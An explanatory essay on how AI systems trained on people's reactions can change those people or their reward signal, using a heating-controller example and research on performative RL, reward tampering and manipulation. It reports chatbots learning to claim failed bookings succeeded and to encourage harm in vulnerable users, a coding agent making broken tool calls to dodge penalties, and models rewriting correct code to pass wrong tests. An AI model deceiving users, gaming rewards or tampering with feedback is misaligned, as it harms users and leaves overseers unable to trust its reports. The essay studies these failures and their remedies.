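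With an agent that acts, there is more to go wrong, because the policy also changes which situations are reachable. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty for concentrating on a few combinations of situation and action, which makes the best policy react less sharply to a change in the environment. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised reward if the penalty's strength λ satisfies

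λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) ÷ (1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of situations, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the reward and transition functions react to the policy. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With 10 situations, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the theorem's guarantee that retraining settles requires λ to be about 2 million. The total reward can't exceed 10 if no single reward exceeds 1, so with a penalty that large, the reward would have almost no influence on the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well settle with a much weaker penalty.

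*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, October 2025) proposes a way to look for the optimum instead. The method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, runs the changed policy in the environment that policy produces, then does the same in the opposite direction and compares the two rewards. It repeats this many times to estimate which way to move the policy. Chen and Huang describe it as the first method to reach the optimal policy with a number of trials that grows only polynomially as the required precision increases. That claim needs some qualification, because *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) had already bounded the distance between stable and optimal policies, and therefore how close retraining gets to the optimum. Chen and Huang's method can get as close as the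 developer likes, provided that the environment reacts smoothly, every situation keeps coming up, and a penalty again outweighs the environment's reactions.

The method beat repeated retraining in a simulation, but it would be slow in a building. Halving the tolerated error takes roughly 16 times as many trials, and each trial means running a slightly different policy on real people and waiting for them to adjust.

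People also don't always react smoothly. A tenant may put up with 18°C and move out at 17.5°C. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) examines which kinds of stability are still possible when there is no limit on how sharply the environment reacts. A single stable policy may then not exist, so the paper considers mixtures, in which the agent draws a policy at random for each run and the environment reacts to the one drawn. A mixture is *locally* stable if changing any one decision, and otherwise carrying on as before, brings no gain on average. It is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better in the same environments. A fairly simple learning rule gets as close to local stability as desired, however abruptly the environment reacts, but global stability can't always be achieved.

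In Mandal's counterexample, an agent has to survive a chain of stages. In a version with two stages and two actions at each, the first action is safe in world A and the second fails half the time, while in world B the reverse is true. The environment becomes whichever world is worse for the policy in use. A mixture that chooses almost at random and lands in each world half the time survives 56% of runs. Changing its choice at one stage does not change that figure, so it is locally stable. But a policy that always took the first action would survive 62.5% of runs in those same worlds, because it would survive every run in A and a quarter of the runs in B. Similarly, a provider that tests one change at a time could find no way to improve a policy, even though a coordinated set of changes would improve it.

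If the transition functions stay close to some reference, learning can approach global stability to within a gap proportional to their distance from that reference. Mandal calls this gap unavoidable, but the proof that it must be proportional applies only to learners with a limited number of trial runs. Without that limit, the proven minimum gap grows only with the square of the distance, so it is much smaller when the environment reacts weakly.

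### Incentives that the training method uncovers

In the drifting flat example, the agent has no incentive to change anybody, but a feedback loop can create one. Krueger and colleagues call a shift that a system causes in its own data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Snow would shift the data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but the predictor didn't cause the snow. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does cause a shift in its own data, and that shift is desirable.

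Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning method discovers that such a shift improves its performance. They built two very small tests in which the shift does improve performance, but the designer doesn't want the learner to exploit it.

In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easy to predict in the next round. It can therefore improve its later accuracy by deliberately making a bad prediction.

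In the second, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is built to count only the present reward, so it should defect every time.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Adding population-based training, which copies the best-scoring learners over the worst, often made them fail, especially with large populations and frequent copying. Population-based training is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer procedure adjusts the learners. Each learner still gave no weight to future reward, but the outer procedure compared scores after several rounds, when earlier cooperation had already raised them.

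Surprisingly, learners also failed when the copying took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so collects the point. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so copying the high scorers spreads cooperation, even though any cooperator would gain half a point by defecting now. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer procedure. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates what each action is worth, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

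Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so whichever learner arrives next gets the benefit of an investment. In housing, that would mean moving each controller to a different flat every night. A controller that had driven out a cold-sensitive tenant would leave the quieter flat to a competitor. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, with one exception. With ten learners and copying after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

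Swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender. The example of the flat suggests one way it can fail. If every controller follows the same rule, each one moves into a flat that another has already cooled, and the temperature keeps falling by 0.025°C a step. Swapping doesn't prevent this because it only removes the reward for causing a shift, and this shift did not depend on a reward.

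The recommender also showed how testing could miss the problem. Population-based training increased the drift only among recommenders whose predictions were more than 60% accurate, and it produced less drift than ordinary training among weaker ones. A provider that tested an early, less accurate version might therefore conclude that its training method was harmless.

### Loops without retraining

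As with the writing assistant, a feedback loop can form without retraining if the model's output changes something it later reads. The definition still applies, except that the altered data determine what the agent does next instead of what it learns.

A coding agent can create a feedback loop when it builds on its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 36 programming problems whose requirements grew over three to eight stages. At each stage the agent started a fresh session with the new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation, so an early design choice could influence later work only through the code. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5% of runs. *Erosion*, the share of the program's complexity in functions with too many branches, rose in 77%. In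 one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated the same block for each new option instead of writing a shared helper.

Some of this probably comes from programs getting bigger, since erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human-written projects. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step added a whole feature, while a step in a human project could be anything from a small fix to months of work. Telling the agents to avoid sloppy patterns gave them a cleaner start, but in most cases the code then deteriorated about as quickly as it did without the instruction. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last.

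Feedback inside a single conversation can have a similar effect. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which one model acted as both author and judge, revising college application essays five times in response to its own scores and comments. Human readers scored the essays by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the final round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The shared history, rather than general leniency, seems to have led author and judge into the same mistakes. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The paper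 also describes another group's experiment from the same year, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

Both of those models are old, but newer ones have related problems. According to *COBALT* (2026), recent models that receive wrong test results often rewrite correct code to satisfy them. Training on deliberately faulty tests reduces this but does not eliminate it.

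An agent's stored memories can sustain a feedback loop across many conversations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that saved its past cases and their ratings, and tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was steady until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. The rating reflected the simulated customer's actual reaction, and the memory recorded it correctly.

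That result comes from one simulated run. Most of Shao and colleagues' other evidence on ratings uses memories they wrote by hand, so it is better evidence of how agents respond to such memories than of how often they would form. In a separate test, a coding agent built its own memories by summarising strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. When given those summaries, it refused 54% of harmful coding requests, down from 99%. Telling it to treat memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 67%.

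### When a loop corrects itself

One objection is that feedback usually makes systems more accurate. A thermostat works by feedback, and if a learning controller makes the room too cold, someone turns up the heat and the controller learns from the correction.

The flat example shows when this is right. At each step, the controller closes a fraction a of the gap between the room's temperature and the one the occupants want, and the occupants close a further fraction b by adapting. Leaving out the energy-saving pull, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.6, so the gap shrinks towards zero. If the controller overreacts, with a = 2.2, the multiplier is −1.3, and the room swings between too hot and too cold by growing amounts. People can also react in the opposite direction. If an evening in a cold room makes them want more warmth than before,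 b is negative. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.4, the gap grows by 10% a step.

The errors die away, or *damp*, when a + b lies between 0 and 2. The original flat easily meets that condition, yet it still cooled to 18.3°C. Its loop corrects the difference between the room's temperature and the preferred one, but nothing in it corrects a shift in both together. A loop reliably corrects an error only if its signal compares the result with something the loop doesn't change.

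Several recent systems build in such a comparison. *Live-Evo* (2026) describes an agent that measures how much its stored advice helps by comparing its results with those of the same agent without memory. The agent gives more weight to advice that helps and less to advice that hurts, and it adds a new lesson to memory only if a repeat of the task shows a statistically significant improvement. Kongsilp's shopping models similarly kept most of their gains when the true outcome of each purchase determined what they learned from.

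*EvoRec* (2026) shows that removing a safeguard can turn a growing advantage into a shrinking one. This recommender stores strategies for repairing its own mistakes, and replays a failed recommendation to check whether a repair would have worked. Its advantage grew from 2.4% to 2.9% over three days as the store filled up. Without a component called ERROR-MEMORY, the advantage shrank from 2.1% to 1.5% over four days because misleading strategies piled up. Both changes are small and were measured over a few days.

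Detecting the drift in the flat would take a record of the actual temperature, because asking the occupants whether they are comfortable wouldn't reveal it. Their preference has moved with the room, so they would truthfully report being a quarter of a degree too cold, just as they would have months earlier. The record would not settle whether the drift is bad, since people who are healthy and content at 18.3°C have saved energy and given up little.

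If the landlord decides that the change is bad, resetting the controller won't be enough to undo it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent that keeps lasting knowledge only in numbered versions, which its operators test before release and can roll back. Rolling back restores the agent but not whatever it has changed in the meantime. After 100 steps, the flat's occupants prefer about 18.6°C, so a controller reset to 21°C would make the room 2.4 degrees too warm for them, and their complaints would lead it to lower the temperature again.

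## When changing the person or the signal pays better than helping

In the cooling flat, the occupants' preferences drifted although the controller gained nothing from the drift. The problem gets worse when changing the person raises the reward.

In the illustrative scores for Ruth's evenings, a warm evening without overrides scores −0.8, a cold one on which she turns the dial twice scores −1.8, and a cold one on which nobody touches the dial scores +0.8. Suppose the controller responds to the dial so slowly that she gives up after five cold evenings. Over H evenings, keeping her warm scores −0.8H, while wearing her down scores 5 × (−1.8) + 0.8 × (H − 5), which is 0.8H − 13. Keeping her warm scores better over eight evenings or fewer, and wearing her down scores better over nine or more. Over 30 evenings, keeping her warm scores −24 and wearing her down scores +11, although it leaves her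 as cold on the last evening as on the first.

The general argument has five premises:

1. The agent maximises inferred reward, added up over several steps.
2. That reward depends on the person's state (what she wants, what she believes, whether she still bothers to react) and on the process that records and scores her reactions.
3. The agent's actions can change the person or the process.
4. At least one such change raises the total reward by more than improving her situation would.
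5. Training finds the behaviour that produces this change.

If all five conditions hold, the trained agent will change the person or the signal instead of helping. Trial and error makes any behaviour that leads to high reward more likely, so the agent doesn't need to understand people or intend to manipulate them.

The second premise holds for any inferred reward, since the system calculates that reward from a person's reactions. The third is hard to deny for a system that controls someone's heating or writes their code. Most of the disagreement is about the other three. Whether wearing Ruth down increases the system's reward depends on how quickly she gives up and how many evenings count towards the total. Even if it does, training may never discover the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues describe such an incentive as present but not revealed.

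### Resignation, lost messages and a loophole

When Ruth gives up on the dial, the controller has influenced a person. It could also reduce the recorded overrides without affecting her. Suppose it learns that restarting its radio at busy times loses some of the dial's messages. Ruth complains as often as before, but fewer of her complaints reach the log. Raising the recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it is called *reward tampering*.

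Or suppose the provider's formula ignores overrides after midnight, and the controller schedules its coldest hours for then. Ruth reacts normally, the log is accurate and the formula runs as written, but the formula is badly designed and the controller exploits the gap.

The remedies differ too. Rewriting the formula closes the midnight gap, and a separate wire from the dial to the log protects the messages, but neither would get Ruth to start complaining again.

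Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, also separate tampering from exploiting a poorly designed reward formula. They distinguish altering the reward function itself, for instance by changing the program that calculates the score, from corrupting the information that the function receives. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score without playing well.

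They also give a test for when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent has an *instrumental goal* of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this requires a path from one of the agent's actions, through the event, to the reward. The agent can't have the goal without such a path, but it may lack the goal even with one, because the effect along the path may be negligible or negative. The second and third premises of the argument are that such a path exists, and the fourth is that the agent gains by following it.

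When people's feedback trains the reward function, influence and tampering overlap. An agent that persuades its users to approve of bad work changes both the users and the function that later scores the work. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering*. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, because securing the software does not help a user whom the agent has already persuaded.

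### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A single fixed reward function can't represent a person whose judgement changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that can, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has a set of situations s, a set of actions a, and a set of the person's possible states of mind θ. The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in state of mind θ would give to action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each combination of next situation and next state of mind, so the agent's actions can change the person who rates them.

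In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing returns him to his original self. The original Bob rates doing nothing at +10 and being shown the theories at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown more theories at +100.

Suppose Bob rates each action by the preferences he has at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these ratings *real-time reward*. Bob initially rates the first theory at −100, but after becoming a conspiracy theorist, he rates each later one at +100.

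| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of 10H and showing Bob the theories yields 100H − 200, so changing him yields more over three or more steps. An agent that maximises real-time reward will then change him even though he objects. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when she clicks.

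They also prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible states of mind, nothing is random, and the change from one state to the other can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the change, given enough steps. An initial loss, however large, doesn't prevent this, because it occurs once while the gain recurs at every step.

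Judging the system a success because Bob really does end up happier assumes that +100 from one Bob and −100 from the other are on the same scale, and that adding them makes sense. In another example from the same paper, a person in one state of mind rates doing nothing at 5 and an influencing action at 0. The influence puts her in a state in which she rates everything 20 points higher, so the ratings become 25 and 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing. But over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The policy with the highest reward therefore goes against her preference in both states, and its extra reward comes only from her rating everything higher.

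Adjusting the ratings doesn't solve the problem either. The original Bob could protect himself by rating the theories at −10,000, but the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and the model has no rule for when this should stop.

### Whose rating should count

An alternative is to judge the agent's actions only by Bob's original preferences. Under this *initial reward*, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at every step, whatever he later thinks, so the agent doesn't show them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the agent will keep him that way, and if he recovered his earlier views, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

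Optimizing initial reward can even lead an agent to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. If he becomes one, he will hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he gets.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count.

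| Objective | Whose rating counts | What the agent does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Shows him theories if there are three steps or more | Rewards changing the person |
| Final | The person at the end | Shows him theories, even with one step | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him as it found him | Lock-in |
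| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving that development, and can still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter his development | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him as it found him | Misses later harm and plans poorly |
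| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Each objective either risks influence that people would reject or is so cautious that in many cases the agent can't act. The last objective sometimes permits action. If Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every future Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, the system may encourage either career. But the two versions of Bob agree on nothing, so the system can't act in his case.

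The final-reward row matters for chatbots because Carroll and colleagues see the usual training on human feedback as close to it. A reviewer rates an answer after reading it, so if a flattering or overconfident answer changes how she judges it, the rating reflects her changed judgment.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. They describe Diana, a tired woman whose digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while tired and is glad of them once energised. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the recommender to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about what kind of change each one is.

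Several of the objectives also need a definition of doing nothing. In the flat, this could mean switching the boiler off, leaving it at 21°C or bringing back the old manual thermostat. Each definition would give a different estimate of how far the controller has changed Ruth.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

An agent may also be able to choose what it learns about a person without changing her. Suppose the controller can ask Ruth once a day whether 18°C is warm enough. She would say yes at six, after cycling home, but no at nine, after hours at her desk. If a yes lets the controller save energy and earn more reward, it will ask at six, in effect picking her answer even though she answers honestly.

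Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far. Let h be the complete history of its actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. Averaging the reward functions by those probabilities gives e(h), the reward function the agent expects to be right. The process is *unriggable* if

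Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the outset and from any later point. What the agent learns may still surprise it, but it can't push the average outcome in a direction it prefers. The controller's question is riggable, because asking at six and asking at nine lead to different averages.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, which the agent can find out about but not choose:

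P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here μ is one of the environments the agent might be in. The agent infers from its history which μ is likely, and μ determines the reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with its colour to be assigned by a coin toss. It should win with whichever colour it gets, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it earns its reward by losing. Whether or not it swaps them, the chance that its reward function favours white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

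Riggable processes can also lead an agent to lose reward by the standards of every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so it asks the mother. If asking her loses the child a point, it still asks her, because it ends up with 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been a point better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

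They also trained small agents on a grid that contained both parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said doctor. An agent that asked could then earn a reward of at most 1, by going to the stethoscope. An agent that didn't ask stayed uncertain, so half the banker's reward still counted. The trained agent went to the money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward function. In the flat, a controller would act similarly if it stayed uncertain about Ruth because any clear answer would mean using more energy.

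They propose tying the reward to something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on. In the flat, the reward would be based on the temperatures that the tenants would have chosen with the old thermostat.

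The provider would have to estimate those temperatures and could get them wrong. The remedy also makes the controller ignore any change of mind it caused, even a good one. Carroll and colleagues find the same weakness in the natural-shifts objective. The remedy also conflicts with users' reasonable wish to be able to correct the controller while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Ruth can correct the controller's goals at any time, whether and when she does so will depend partly on what the controller has done.

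### Simulated users who can be talked into things

The argument's last premise is that training finds the behaviour that gets the most reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns.

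In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if the tool had worked, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, people discussed harmful temptations such as drug use and rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

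Every simulated user in those runs could be won over by bad advice, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users in the therapy-like setting to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. It told them apart by the user description that came with each conversation. In the main version, the vulnerable users seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

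Maximising the reward requires this, since honest advice scores better with most users and encouragement scores better with a few. It also makes the harm hard to find. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with 2% of its users. If all users talk to it equally often, that is 1.8% of all conversations, and an auditor who read 100 at random would have about a one in six chance of finding no harmful advice. Standard tests also failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on toxicity or on *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the facts.

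The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so it could have given a developer false confidence. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot largely stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy-like setting the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

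When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of any intention. But it does suggest that the reasoning could reassure a reviewer who read it.

The experiment used only simulated users, written so that harmful behaviour would earn more reward. It therefore assumed the fourth premise and tested the fifth. Its results can't establish how often real feedback rewards manipulation, but they make it hard to argue that a model wouldn't learn to manipulate users when feedback rewards it, or that prior safety training would prevent this.

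### What happened with real users

A milder form of the problem appeared in a commercial chatbot within months. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

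The update had passed OpenAI's usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update. It later promised to add such a test. The case is good evidence that approval from real users can push a model towards flattery. It doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause, since several changes arrived together. It also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences, because flattery can win a good rating without changing them.

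In March 2026 the software company Cursor described a system that depends much more directly on its users. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from its users in five-hour cycles. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) from interactions with the current version. The system converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests to catch any serious decline. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to replace.

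When Cursor compared versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are probably at least partly real improvements, but the first two measures could also improve if users checked edits less carefully. Recorded approval in the flat likewise rose when the occupants got tired of objecting.

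Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. One was to make invalid *tool calls*, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt earns 0. If a task has a 30% chance of success, trying it earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the agent does better by making a broken call, which is discarded and earns 0. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so trying would earn more on average if there were any chance of success.

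The other, subtler method Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed through its monitoring and changed the reward.

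Both behaviours exploited gaps in the scoring rule, although the broken calls come close to tampering because they determined which outcomes reached the scorer. They show that a model trained on real users can learn to score well without helping, and that the developer may find out only afterwards. Neither shows a model changing what its users want.

### Shorter horizons

Shortening an agent's horizon removes some influence, because the agent no longer counts the later gains that would outweigh its initial loss of reward. If it takes nine evenings for wearing Ruth down to increase the controller's total reward, the provider could make the controller count only the next eight. Bob would likewise be safe from a recommender that counted only two steps.

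A short horizon can also introduce other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that counts only the next click will use it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. They also construct a case in which the influence wears off. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. It beats doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would find no problem at either.

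It may not even be clear how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, without planning, and always picks the one with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session. Its developer regularly retrains the predictions on what happened after each choice, which includes the effect of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. A heating controller that chose each action by its predicted effect on overrides over the next month would in practice have a one-month horizon.

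The experiments offer little evidence that short horizons are safe. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to lie and manipulate in conversations of one or two turns. Runs with horizons of up to ten steps were not significantly more harmful, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training. A short horizon also makes the controller in the flat less useful, because it can't warm the living room before Ruth gets home if it looks only a quarter of an hour ahead.

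### A fixed target or a fixed judge

Assistance games seem to avoid the problem because they tie the reward to θ, which in these games stands for what the person wants. If θ is a fixed fact about Ruth, and the agent correctly models how her behaviour depends on it, the agent's learning is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. The agent would gain nothing by making her give up on the dial, since she would still want 21°C.

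Both conditions can fail. If the heating changes what Ruth prefers, θ is no longer fixed, and the designer must again choose whether her preferences before or after the change should count. If the agent believes that people who leave the dial alone are comfortable, it will mistake her resignation for contentment. An agent in a real flat also has to train on an estimate of her preferences, so it is rewarded for any behaviour that raises the estimate.

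Another proposal is to freeze the judge, as Kongsilp did with the separate reader of reactions. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this protects the reward function, but the agent can still alter its inputs. A frozen judge that treats silence as approval will do so whatever made Ruth silent. In the booking experiment, the fixed veto model approved conversations in which the chatbot talked people out of travelling.

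Freezing a judge with one person's preferences also brings back lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those patterns past the point when he might have begun to question them. Updating the judge periodically may not help, because by then the chatbot has had time to influence Charlie, and he may confirm the preferences it has reinforced.

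### Are real users harder to game?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to scoring is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

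The 2025 OneRec-V2 Technical Report describes a related problem in a system that recommends short videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou. A recommender trained only against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors, so OneRec-V2 is also trained on what viewers actually do.

For errors that users can see and care about, their reactions are probably a better check than any simulated score. A reward model has fixed blind spots, and a policy can try millions of variations until it finds a blind spot. But a user whose program crashes will notice, whatever the agent told her.

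However, Jackson and colleagues' argument assumes, as they state, that the reward "truly captures what users want". The broken tool calls went unpenalized, even with real users, because the scoring rule discarded the evidence. Cursor caught the excess clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, not the reward. OneRec-V2 likewise had to correct for long videos collecting more watching time than short ones, by comparing each viewing with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. Even then, more time in the app may mean that people enjoy it or that they find it hard to stop.

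Real users are also the people the model has an incentive to influence. They can't object to an error they never see, such as a failed booking that the chatbot reports as a success. Some reward flattery, and the majority's objections don't protect a small group if the model can tell the two apart. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. These versions should be more useful to those organisations, but training them would also give the model more opportunity to learn what a particular group of users will let pass.

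How well users can police an agent therefore depends on what they see and how soon. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often, so that users judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A finished program is harder to fake than one line, but a user who comes back after three hours has seen much less of how the agent produced it. Even then, a security flaw may not show up for months.

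## Side effects that the inferred reward does not register

If users approve a coding agent's program and a security flaw comes to light months later, the flaw may never lower the agent's inferred reward. This can happen without the agent influencing its users, who approved the program honestly and knew of no reason to object.

A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the reward does not count. Mould in the flat is a side effect. Laundry drying faster beside the radiator is also one, so side effects can be harmless or even welcome. The electricity that the flat's controller uses is not a side effect, because the reward includes a term for it, and neither is warm air, because the task requires it. "Change" here means a difference from what would otherwise have happened, which is often hard to determine.

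Designers who write the reward by hand have the same problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking a vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Inferring reward from people's reactions could reduce the need for such a list, since people complain about a broken vase whether or not they listed it in advance, but only if somebody notices the damage soon enough and the system reads that person's reactions.

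### Mould behind the suitcases

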